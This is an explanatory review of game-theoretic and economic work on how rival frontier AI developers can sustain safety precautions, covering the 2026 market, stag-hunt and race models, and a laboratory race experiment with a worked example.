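# Cooperation between AI developers: how it could work and what stands in its way

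## What cooperation between AI developers means

Cooperation between AI developers means that companies building rival AI systems each take proper safety precautions, on the understanding that the others will do the same. It matters most for frontier developers, the companies whose models are among the most capable at the time. These companies compete for customers, money and staff, and any of them may cut safety work or rush a release because it expects its rivals to. Researchers studying the problem draw mostly on economics and game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

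Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the makers of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, led the field in late 2026. The ranking published with Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) on 17 November put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, a little ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis (2026) had placed the best model from a developer that lets others download its systems, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, 12 points behind the leader. Meta and SpaceX also build large models, but Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, judged that they carry little weight in the market. Pejic also argued that OpenAI's heavy losses leave only Anthropic and Google as lasting contenders. This seems at odds with OpenAI's second place in the tests, but it suggests how much money matters.

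Money matters because it buys computing power, and more computing power generally makes for better models. In June 2026, when Anthropic had just filed to sell shares to the public, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s First-Mover IPO Edge Set to Widen Lead Over OpenAI* (2026) said that going first would bring an immediate advantage in securing chips, data centres and talent. Anthropic did go first, and according to Pejic, its stock market debut and a private share sale alongside it raised $107 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's share prospectus, put its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. In the contest for customers, Anthropic took in about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 to OpenAI's $10 billion. It leads among businesses, while ChatGPT still leads among consumers by a shrinking margin.

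### A definition that leaves the rivalry in place

The usual definition comes from *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI. Under this definition, a company cooperates if it invests an acceptable amount in responsible development, and defects if it lets its investment fall below that. Responsible development includes testing a system's safety and security while building it, studying its likely social effects before release, and being willing to delay or abandon a project that fails the tests. Investment is acceptable if it keeps risks at a level most people would find tolerable, backed by evidence most people would find acceptable.

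Developers can cooperate without merging, pooling profits or ending their rivalry. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) describes developers cooperating by taking precautions, "not by ceasing to compete". For example, two firms might each hold back new models until outside testers had checked them for dangerous abilities, and then compete for customers. Business scholars call this mix of cooperation and competition "coopetition". An agreement to fix prices would be cooperation in the everyday sense, but it would harm customers, and competition law exists partly to prevent it.

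The phrase "cooperative AI" can be confusing because it refers to two lines of research. One is about how rival developers can keep up their safety standards under competitive pressure. The other is about whether AI agents acting for different people or firms can bargain, make commitments and avoid needless conflict. Success in either one does not ensure success in the other. For example, rival companies could hold each other to strict safety tests while selling agents that bargain badly.

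### The game between two developers

A simple game shows why firms that want to be careful might still fail to be. Suppose firms A and B are building similar systems, and each chooses to be cautious or reckless without knowing the other's choice. In each cell of the table, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B is cautious | B is reckless |
|---|---|---|
| **A is cautious** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
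| **A is reckless** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If two competing AI developers are both cautious, both sell systems that people can trust and neither falls behind. If only one is cautious, it pays for safety work, loses customers to its rival and suffers from any damage the rival's system may do. The reckless firm gets ahead, but its product may fail. If both are reckless, neither gains an advantage over the other, just as if both had been cautious, but their systems are riskier.

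If A thinks B will be cautious with probability *p*, caution gives A an expected payoff of 4*p*, and recklessness gives 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Caution is at least as good when 4*p* ≥ *p* + 2, which means *p* is at least two thirds. Game theorists call this kind of game a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone.

The stag hunt has two equilibria. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing alone. When both firms are cautious, a firm that switches lowers its payoff from 4 to 3. When both are reckless, a firm that switches lowers its payoff from 2 to 0. So two firms that both prefer the cautious outcome can stay stuck in the reckless one because each doubts that the other will be cautious.

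If the payoff for being reckless alone rises from 3 to 5 and the other payoffs stay the same, recklessness gives A an expected 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 2. This is more than the 4*p* it expects from caution, whatever the value of *p*, so A does better by being reckless even if it is certain its rival will be careful. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Its only equilibrium is mutual recklessness, which gives each firm 2, although both would prefer the 4 they would get from mutual caution.

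Askell and colleagues define a collective action problem as any situation where everyone would do better if all cooperated, yet each believes it is in its own interest not to. The prisoner's dilemma always fits this definition, while the stag hunt fits only when trust is too low. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary of a 2021 review by Robert de Neufville and Seth Baum, makes a related distinction between situations where individual and collective interests diverge and those where they converge, and notes that collective action is generally easier when they converge.

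Which game the developers are in depends largely on how much a firm gains by rushing while others hold back, and nobody has measured that. Askell and colleagues assume that whoever comes first gets at least a moderate advantage. They admit this may be false, since latecomers can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and they present their work as an analysis of the more pessimistic cases. OpenAI had the larger business for years, but Anthropic has since overtaken it. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at a reported $65 billion by the end of July 2026, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025, against a little over $40 billion for OpenAI in August. OpenAI's early lead in revenue evidently did not guarantee a lasting one, though a lead in capital or computing power could last longer than a lead in customers.

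The game leaves out several complications. Real developers choose repeatedly, so a firm that cheats can expect retaliation later. This makes cheating less attractive and steady cooperation more so, and a repeated prisoner's dilemma can come to resemble a stag hunt. Askell and colleagues add that very fast progress would weaken this effect, because a firm that gets far enough ahead may never face another round. They also point out that caution is a matter of degree, that a company can neglect safety unintentionally, and that outsiders may be unable to tell whether it has kept to an agreement. Formal race models include some of these complications.

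### Why customers, courts and regulators may not be enough

Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think this is most likely because customers, liability law and regulation make unsafe products expensive for the firms that sell them. These pressures raise the minimum level of safety to one most people accept. The same pressures act on AI companies, but Askell and colleagues expect them to be weaker.

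Customers can punish an unsafe product only if they can recognise one. Few buyers could judge the safety of aviation software, and a large neural network is even harder to judge because its own developers cannot fully explain its decisions. Waiting to see which systems fail is a poor method when a failure might be catastrophic or irreversible. Developers can also misjudge their own systems, and an overconfident company will spend too little on safety even when its customers would willingly pay for more.

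Liability law has trouble with harms that are spread across many people or are very large. A court cannot easily blame one company for a general loss of trust in what people read online. A disaster might cost more than the company or its insurer could pay, and a company that would already be bankrupt has less reason to prevent further damage. Many of the people harmed would be neither the developer nor its customers. Economists call costs that fall on outsiders negative externalities, and companies tend to spend too little on preventing them.

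Regulators lack information, just as customers do. Rules that are too strict or badly aimed can also discourage useful work or even add to the danger, companies can move to countries with more lenient rules, and the technology can change faster than the rules. When Askell and colleagues wrote, very little regulation dealt with AI specifically, so this part of their argument is more dated than the rest. Their point about information holds up better, because even a regulator with full legal powers has to know which systems are dangerous.

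Competition then adds to the effect of these weak incentives. One company cuts its safety work to move faster, which improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's. The others cut theirs to catch up. If all of them do this, they finish in roughly the same order as if none had. Askell and colleagues mostly assume that companies care only about profit. They don't believe this, but they use the assumption to study a bad case. They warn that treating companies this way can help make it true.

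People who run AI companies now describe the danger in similar terms. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom" that makes the risks of AI more acute.

### Five factors that favour cooperation

For any payoffs, a firm does better by being cautious when

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*

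where *a* is its payoff for mutual caution, *b* for being cautious alone, *c* for being reckless alone and *d* for mutual recklessness. Askell and colleagues read five factors off this inequality, one for each quantity in it. The table applies them to the stag hunt above, moving one payoff at a time by a single point.

| Factor | What changes | Trust needed for caution to pay |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | *p*, the belief that the rival will be cautious, rises | still two thirds, but easier to reach |
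| Shared upside | *a* rises from 4 to 5 | falls to one half |
| Low exposure | *b* rises from 0 to 1 | falls to one half |
| Low advantage | *c* falls from 3 to 2 | falls to one half |
| Shared downside | *d* falls from 2 to 1 | falls to one half |

In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual caution can be an equilibrium only if *a*, the payoff when both developers are cautious, is at least as large as *c*, the payoff to a developer who is reckless while the other is cautious. Someone therefore has to raise *a* or lower *c*. Trust alone can't make mutual caution an equilibrium, and neither can making the outcome worse when both are reckless.

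OpenAI gave examples from other industries. The European Union required lead-free solder in electronics sold there, so a manufacturer that complied had little to fear from one that did not (low exposure). A company that makes USB connectors to its own design gains nothing, because they will not fit most devices (low advantage). After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, American nuclear operators set up and paid for a private body to evaluate their plants, since one plant's failure had hurt them all (shared downside). These comparisons make cooperation between AI developers look somewhat easier than it is. Anyone can see that a plug does not fit, and an inspector can test solder for lead, but a shortfall in safety research is much harder to see from outside.

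The factors also reinforce one another. A firm that shows it is careful gives its rivals more reason to be careful, and a firm that visibly cuts corners gives them less. Close competition makes cooperation harder, according to Askell and colleagues, because saving a little time can then change who leads. By that reasoning, late 2026 is a hard time to start cooperating, because three companies are close together at the top of the rankings.

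Some competitive pressure favours caution, though. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and reports that those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. In the game, this raises the payoff for being cautious alone. The evidence is one executive's account of their own company, and the effect has limits even there. Amodei's September essay commits Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators whatever its rivals do, but treats common limits on the rate of progress as a matter for the whole industry. Mowshowitz finds the same division in the prospectus. On this reading, Anthropic will not slow down by itself, and says it would lose to its rivals without AI that helps to build better AI. A firm acting alone can apparently sustain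 only some precautions.

### Four strategies

Askell and colleagues propose four ways to make cooperation more likely. One is for developers and others to correct mistaken beliefs, such as the belief that safety risks are negligible or that the companies' interests conflict more than they do. It also helps if each firm knows that the others share its worries, and that they know this too. In a stag hunt, this knowledge may be all they need to cooperate.

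Developers can also do research together, for example on shared tests, defences against misuse, or methods of proving that a system behaves as intended. A safety technique that everyone can use makes it easier for developers to be cautious, and working together helps each firm understand what the others are doing. Commercial secrets, security and competition law all limit this collaboration.

The third proposal is openness. A company can explain its release decisions, admit visitors or pay outsiders to find faults in its systems. Askell and colleagues would keep private any details that would help people misuse the technology. They suggest that rivals take turns opening up in small steps, so that neither risks much at any point.

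Finally, governments, investors, customers and the industry itself can reward high standards and penalise low ones, through public praise and criticism, money, legal penalties or perks such as early access to the newest computing hardware. Incentives are the most direct way to change the payoffs, so they are the natural remedy if the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. They also raise the question of who should set them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial racing is dangerous but doubts that the industry should police itself, least of all under the guidance of the company currently winning. In their review, De Neufville and Baum found that government regulation, private markets and self-organisation were each unlikely to cover every case alone, and favoured a mix of them.

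## When rival developers would hold back: models of the race

Since 2013, researchers have built models of AI races that add some of the complications missing from the simple two-firm game. The models show when profit-seeking rivals would hold back. Their numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured the quantities that matter most.

### One choice of safety and one winner

In an early model that most later ones cite, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses once how much safety *s* to apply, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, so the risk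 depends only on the winning team's precautions.

A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds. The number *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are *n* teams and none of them knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that trims its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by about *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *s* × *e*. On the other side, the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of *ε*. Teams stop trimming when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

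*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. More teams and more enmity therefore mean less safety. A larger *μ* means more safety, because skill then decides the race and cutting corners gains little.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the game for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. When everyone's capability is public, the most capable team always wins, and it takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. Their formulas give the following risks of disaster when *μ* is 1.

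| | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk. Extra teams usually raise it, but they can lower it when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. With *μ* at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

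Surprisingly, the risk is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Whether private or public knowledge is the next safest depends on the model's other parameters. With two teams, full enmity and *μ* at 2, the risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if all capabilities are public. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) found that public knowledge is less risky than private knowledge, with some exceptions.

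In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought total ignorance was close to the real situation, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Today anyone can compare the leading models, and the gaps between them are small, which resembles the model's case of public information and a narrow lead. But teams in the model can use information only to judge how close the race is. Each team chooses once, so none can slow down in response to a rival slowing down.

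### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that respond to each other. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed of development from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability *A* is the sum of its past speeds, and the frontier is the higher of the two firms' capabilities. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do.

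There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Once the frontier passes it, a disaster can strike at any moment. The hazard rate λ measures how likely this is. A rate of 0.3 means about a 26% chance of disaster within one unit of time. The rate may grow with the distance above the threshold. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good, whichever firm caused it. Even during a pause, the existing models stay risky until safety catches up.

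Before any disaster, firm *i* with rival *j* earns profits at the rate

exp(*α* × *A*ᵢ − *β* × *A*ⱼ)

so its own capability raises its profits at rate *α*, and its rival's capability lowers them at rate *β*. Fudenberg and Koh take *α* to be larger than *β*, which means that both firms gain if they advance together. The firms discount future profits at rate *r* and care about nothing else.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In racing, both firms always go at speed 1. In pacing, firms that are level move along the safety threshold at speed *g* and run no risk. If one falls behind, it races to catch up, and the leader decides whether to wait for it. They ask which pattern is a Markov perfect equilibrium, in which each firm's strategy depends only on current positions and is the best reply from every position that could arise.

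Take *α* = 2, *β* = 1, *g* = ½ and *r* = 3, with a constant hazard above the threshold, and start the firms level with each other on the threshold. Per unit of current profit, pacing together is worth

1 / (*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)) = 1 / (3 − 0.5) = 0.40

and racing together is worth

1 / (*r* − (*α* − *β*) + λ) = 1 / (2 + λ).

The main theorem divides the possible hazards into three ranges. In this example the cutoffs between them are 0.5 and 1.

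| Hazard | What Fudenberg and Koh prove | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Racing is an equilibrium, and permanent pacing cannot be | At 0.3, racing is worth 0.435 and pacing 0.40 |
| Between the cutoffs | Racing and pacing are both equilibria | At 0.9, racing is worth 0.345 and pacing 0.40 |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Pacing is an equilibrium, and universal racing is not | At 1.2, racing is worth 0.313 and pacing 0.40 |

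If the hazard grows with distance, the same cutoffs apply to an "effective hazard", the constant rate at which racing would have the same value as it does under the growing hazard.

The lower cutoff is the hazard at which the extra growth from a joint race equals the extra danger. When both firms speed up from *g* to 1, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), which is 0.5 in the example. If the hazard is below that, both firms would rather race, and either can bring the race about alone. A firm that races from a level start can never fall behind, so whatever its rival does, it faces the same danger as in a joint race and earns at least as much. At a hazard of 0.3, racing guarantees it at least 0.435, so it will not accept 0.40.

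A hazard of 0.3 makes a disaster about 95% likely within ten units of time. The firms accept this risk because they discount the future heavily and care only about their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that also cared about society's losses would find pacing easier to sustain.

The upper cutoff concerns a firm whose rival is determined to race. Suppose the firm is slightly ahead and exactly on the safety threshold. If it slows to speed *g*, nobody is in danger until the rival catches up, but the firm gives up growth of (1 − *g*)*α*, which is 1 in the example. This is more than the 0.5 the firms give up by slowing together, because the rival keeps advancing and reducing the firm's profits. The short period of safety is not worth this loss at a hazard of 0.9, but it is at 1.2, where racing in every position is therefore no longer a best reply.

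Between the cutoffs, then, a firm wants to match its rival's choice to pace or race. This is the stag hunt again. The theory does not predict which equilibrium the firms will reach, but laboratory games give some evidence.

Pacing is not guaranteed even above the upper cutoff, because the argument against racing there depends on one firm having a lead. If the firms are exactly level and one races regardless, the other would lose profits by slowing down without reducing the danger, which depends only on the frontier. In a variant with hidden progress, where Fudenberg and Koh use a less demanding kind of equilibrium, mutual racing from a level start remains an equilibrium at every level of hazard.

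The starting position also matters. If the frontier is already far above the threshold, firms prefer to keep racing, because waiting for safety would mean a long period of danger with no growth. The model's formulas imply that, at a hazard of 0.9 in the example, tied firms will pause only if they are within about 0.06 of the threshold. Two racing firms cover that distance in about 0.12 units of time. The exact figure applies only to the example, but it suggests that firms that could have agreed to pace may soon lose the chance.

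Faster safety progress makes pacing easier. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and pacing becomes possible at a hazard of 0.3. Patience doesn't affect the cutoffs if the hazard is constant, but it helps if the hazard grows during the race, because patient firms give more weight to the dangerous later stages.

There is a little evidence about which range the leading companies think they are in. An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), opens with an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Someone asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would favour a pause if every competitor paused too, and he replied "I think so." Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Their answers fit a hazard above the lower cutoff, but such answers are easy to give when nobody is offering that kind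 of pause.

### Can a greater danger make things worse?

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) argues that firms do not hold back more when the danger is greater. In the model, two players race to deploy artificial general intelligence, a system that can do all human cognitive work. The first to succeed gains a decisive advantage, and the other gets almost nothing. If the system is unsafe, the catastrophe hits both players, whoever deployed it.

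A player deciding whether to deploy or wait therefore faces the same catastrophe either way, so its harm cancels out of the comparison, however large it is. Tan calls the resulting set of conditions, in which players deploy although they expect to lose by it, the "suicide region". A more harmful catastrophe makes this region larger because it lowers the expected payoff from deploying without changing the pressure to go first. As remedies, Tan suggests making developers liable for the damage and sharing the prize with the loser.

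The two results differ mainly in whether a firm's restraint changes what its rival does. Tan assumes the rival will accelerate regardless. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms watch each other and can each hold back if the other does, so they can avoid the danger, and they gain more from avoiding it when it is greater. Even in their model, a firm that is level with a rival determined to race is in the position Tan describes.

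The size of the prize matters as well. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that falls behind keeps earning and can catch up. This seems closer to the commercial contest so far, in which Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue within months. The assumption may not hold for a system powerful enough to make its owner's lead permanent, which is the case that concerns Tan.

### Threatening to race

Firms can also base their behaviour on what has happened so far. A player using a grim trigger strategy cooperates until someone defects, then punishes forever. In Fudenberg and Koh's version, both firms pace along the threshold, and if either leaves it, both race from then on.

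They prove that this works whenever pacing together is worth at least as much as racing together at every point along the path, provided the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, (1 − *g*)*α*. At a hazard of 0.9 in the example, the rival responds at once, so a firm that breaks away gains no lead and ends up with 0.345 instead of 0.40. At 0.3, the threat of racing is useless because the firms would rather race anyway. At 1.2, the threat is not credible because a firm with a lead would rather slow down than carry it out, but pacing is an equilibrium without the threat.

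The lower limit for pacing is therefore the same with a grim trigger as with strategies that depend only on current positions. In the basic model each firm sees the other's capability exactly, so neither can start a race by mistake. Real firms could misread a rival's progress, and under a grim trigger a single error would commit both to a permanent race that neither wanted. A milder rule, under which firms race for a while and then return to pacing, would make such errors less harmful but also weaken the threat. Fudenberg and Koh do not analyse such a rule.

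In the model, firms can cooperate in ways that make the world less safe. If profits grow fast enough compared with the hazard and the discount rate, there is an equilibrium in which the firms take turns racing above the safety threshold. Both earn more than they would by pacing, and both prefer it. This equilibrium does not arise with the numbers used here.

### Models that rivals cannot see

Companies develop and test AI models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this by assuming that a model stays hidden for a time *L* and only then becomes visible and starts to produce profits and risk. The assumption that models pose no risk before release is a simplification, because companies use unreleased models themselves.

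A delay lets a firm race while its rival, seeing nothing wrong, keeps pacing. By the time the rival notices and starts to race too, the cheat has a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*, which it keeps. With a constant hazard, the value of cheating is

B(*L*) = ∫₀ᴸ exp(−(*r* − *α* + *βg* + λ)*s*) d*s* + exp(*β*(1 − *g*)*L*) × ∫_L^∞ exp(−(*r* − *α* + *β* + λ)*s*) d*s*

where the first integral covers the time before the rival notices and the second the race that follows. At a hazard of 0.9, the numbers in the example turn this into

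B(*L*) = 1/2.4 − (1/2.4 − 1/2.9) × exp(−2.4*L*).

With no delay, cheating is worth 0.345, the same as a joint race. With a very long delay, it is worth almost 0.417, more than the 0.40 from pacing. Cheating and pacing are worth the same when exp(−2.4*L*) is about 0.232, which gives a delay *L* of about 0.61. Pacing can be a Nash equilibrium if a rival's progress becomes visible sooner than that, but not if it takes longer.

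The longest delay that pacing can survive depends heavily on the hazard.

| Hazard | Longest delay at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | none |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | any |

When the hazard is above 1, a firm would not want to race even if it could do so in secret forever, because the danger outweighs all the growth it would gain. Visibility matters most when the danger is just large enough to make pacing worthwhile.

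These delays have no fixed length in months. One unit of time in the example is how long it takes the firm's weight on future profits to fall by 95%, which depends on its discount rate. Applying the result would also require estimating how fast profits grow with capability and how dangerous the systems are. It is clearer that a firm can gain by committing to reveal its internal progress, because this allows its rival to keep pacing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that a firm could do this through an outside evaluator working inside the company, such as the research organisation METR.

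*Racing to Ruin* reaches a similar conclusion from different assumptions. In its model, a firm that stops can never restart, and its rival learns of the stop only after a random delay. If the average delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. If the average delay is short and some further conditions hold, the firms overshoot their stopping point by an amount roughly proportional to that delay.

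This appears to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information increases the danger, but the models differ in what firms learn and when. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how close the race is before making a single choice, while in Fudenberg and Koh's, firms learn what a rival is doing in time to respond.

### More than two firms

Fudenberg and Koh prove their theorem only for two firms, although at least three companies are close to the frontier. For the game in which firms cannot restart after stopping, they sketch an argument that the limit on how far the race can go holds for any number of firms, as long as everyone sees every stop immediately.

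In the game with a safety threshold, simple arithmetic suggests that the effect of an extra firm depends on whether it adds to the total damage. If a third firm hurts each of the others as much as the second does, the firms gain less when they all race. In the example, the lower cutoff falls from 0.5 to zero, since *α* − 2*β* is 0, and pacing becomes easier to sustain. If three firms instead divide the same total damage between them, the cutoff stays the same. This is an inference from the model that Fudenberg and Koh do not draw.

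The same reasoning suggests that adding firms creates a more serious difficulty. The danger depends only on the frontier, so a single firm that refuses to hold back is enough to keep everyone at risk. Each additional firm makes it more likely that at least one will refuse.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs in a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab gains from arriving early but bears only part of the danger that its speed adds. When the labs race, they finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule on how much computing power goes into research, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to 4.1%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a published scenario rather than estimating them.

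The models suggest that more competitors usually means more racing. Gan proves that adding labs gives each one more reason to hurry if the industry's total danger at a given level of research stays the same. If every extra lab adds a danger of its own, each lab may slow down a little, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated. Having one lab adopt the safer rule achieves much less than binding all labs to it, because the other labs slow down only part of the way. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) also find that when the same resources are divided among more firms, more goes to speed and less to safety.

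### A danger that nobody can measure

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms know exactly how the hazard depends on the frontier, which real developers do not. If real developers all underestimate the hazard, they may race in conditions where they would have paced had they known its true level.

Uncertainty about the hazard can have the same effect even when the firms are right on average. Suppose the hazard in the example is equally likely to be 0 or 1.2. The average is 0.6, and pacing would be an equilibrium if the hazard were known to be 0.6. But the payoff from racing is 0.5 if the hazard is 0 and 0.3125 if it is 1.2. The average of these, 0.406, is higher than the payoff from pacing, so pacing is no longer an equilibrium. What a firm loses by racing if the technology is dangerous does not offset what it gains if the technology is safe. Nobody has proved a general result of this kind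 for the model, but the calculation follows from its payoffs.

Other considerations favor pacing. Tan cites a standard result in the economics of investment that uncertainty makes it more valuable to delay an irreversible decision, because the investor may learn something by waiting. Firms would therefore have a reason to pace if they could find out how dangerous their systems are while doing so. Firms that dislike risk would also be more cautious than the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, which care only about expected profit. Whether these reasons outweigh the ones against pacing probably depends on whether firms learn more about the danger by studying the systems they have or by building the next ones.

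### Safety that somebody has to produce

In the model, the safety threshold rises at the same speed whether the firms race or pause, and raising it uses no resources. This is probably the model's least realistic assumption, because companies do much of the safety research themselves, with staff and computing power that they could use to advance capabilities.

If firms can neglect this work, *g* falls. Fudenberg and Koh prove that slower safety progress favours racing, so competition could slow the progress that makes pacing possible. If *g* fell from 0.5 to 0.3, the cutoffs would rise to 0.7 and 1.4, and two firms facing a hazard of 0.6 could no longer pace. The link between competition and a lower *g* is an inference, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' finding on divided resources supports it.

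A pause could also free resources for safety. The threshold would then rise faster while the firms waited, and pacing would become more attractive. But if researchers need the most advanced models to learn how to make them safe, a pause would slow safety research, and waiting would achieve less.

More safety work may not be enough by itself. In Gan's model, racing labs use 5% of their computing power for safety. If every lab had to use 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%, still far above the 4.1% under a common rule on research. These figures depend on Gan's assumption that using more computing power for safety has diminishing returns.

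The kind of safety progress matters too. A technique that makes systems less dangerous once they are past the threshold lowers the hazard, and Fudenberg and Koh prove that a lower hazard favours racing. In the example, cutting the hazard from 0.9 to 0.3 would make permanent pacing impossible, so firms that had been running no risk would race and run some. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds a similar effect, which it calls risk compensation, in a model of rival states. When the states are not yet using the riskiest technologies, making those technologies safer tempts them to start, which can cancel or even reverse the benefit. This is a reason to combine safety research with some agreement on speed, not an argument against the research.

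### Firms that disagree about the danger

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the two firms face the same hazard and agree on its size. Suppose instead that firm A estimates it at 0.9 and firm B at 0.3. B expects 0.435 from racing and 0.40 from pacing, so it races. If the firms are level, A cannot reduce the danger by holding back, so it races too, and the less worried firm has in effect decided for both. This is again an inference, but it resembles Armstrong and colleagues' result that the winner's precautions set the risk for everyone. With more firms, the lowest estimate in the group will tend to be lower, which makes pacing harder.

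A trailing firm may also be more willing to take risks than the leader. Stafford and colleagues find that a trailing firm cuts corners when it is highly hostile to the leader and close enough to have a chance. If it is far behind, or only moderately hostile, it waits to do so until it has caught up.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study a related problem, in which each firm fears that the other will never stop. They call such a rival "crazy", but a firm that sincerely saw no danger would behave the same way. When trust is low, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, stopping at once and racing forever are both equilibria. When trust is high, two firms willing to stop are very unlikely to race forever.

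Faster news about whether a rival has stopped can make cooperation harder in this setting. A firm that will soon find out is tempted to keep racing until it knows, and if both firms do this, neither stops. In one numerical example, a firm sees only about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. If news is slow, this is enough for both to stop together, because the hazard is twice the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits. If the average delay is between about 0.56 and 2.3 units of time, waiting for proof is too tempting and both firms race. Below about 0.56 units, cooperation becomes possible again because a firm can stop first and expect a willing rival to follow quickly.

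## How people and language models play laboratory versions of the race

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, racing and pacing can both be equilibria at the same level of danger, and the theory does not determine which one two firms will reach. Two experiments give some evidence. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports how people play a simple race between two companies. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) reports how language models play the same game.

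### The rules and one short race

The game is based on a model that The Anh Han of Teesside University and colleagues introduced in *To regulate or not* (2019). In each round, both companies choose Safe or Unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. Safe moves a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. The companies also divide 4 points of revenue in proportion to their speeds, and a company that chooses Safe pays 1 point for its precautions. If both choose Safe, they earn 1 point each, and if both choose Unsafe, they earn 2 each. If their choices differ, the Unsafe company earns 2.4 and the Safe one 0.6.

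The race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth round and each later one, it ends with probability 0.2, so the average race lasts nine rounds. The company that is ahead at the end wins 100 points, or the two split the prize if they are level. A winner, or each company in a tie, may then suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. The chance of a setback is the maximum risk, which the experimenters set, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the company chose Unsafe. A company that loses the race faces no setback and keeps its earnings from the rounds.

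Here is a race that ends after five rounds, with a maximum risk of 60%.

| Round | A's choice | B's choice | A earns | B earns | A's total steps | B's total steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.4 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 2 | Safe | Unsafe | 0.6 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 4 | Safe | Safe | 1.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 5 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.4 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 6.0 |

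A wins by half a step with 108.4 points, and B keeps 6.6. A chose Unsafe in three of the five rounds, so it has a 36% risk of losing everything, which lowers its expected payoff to 69.4.

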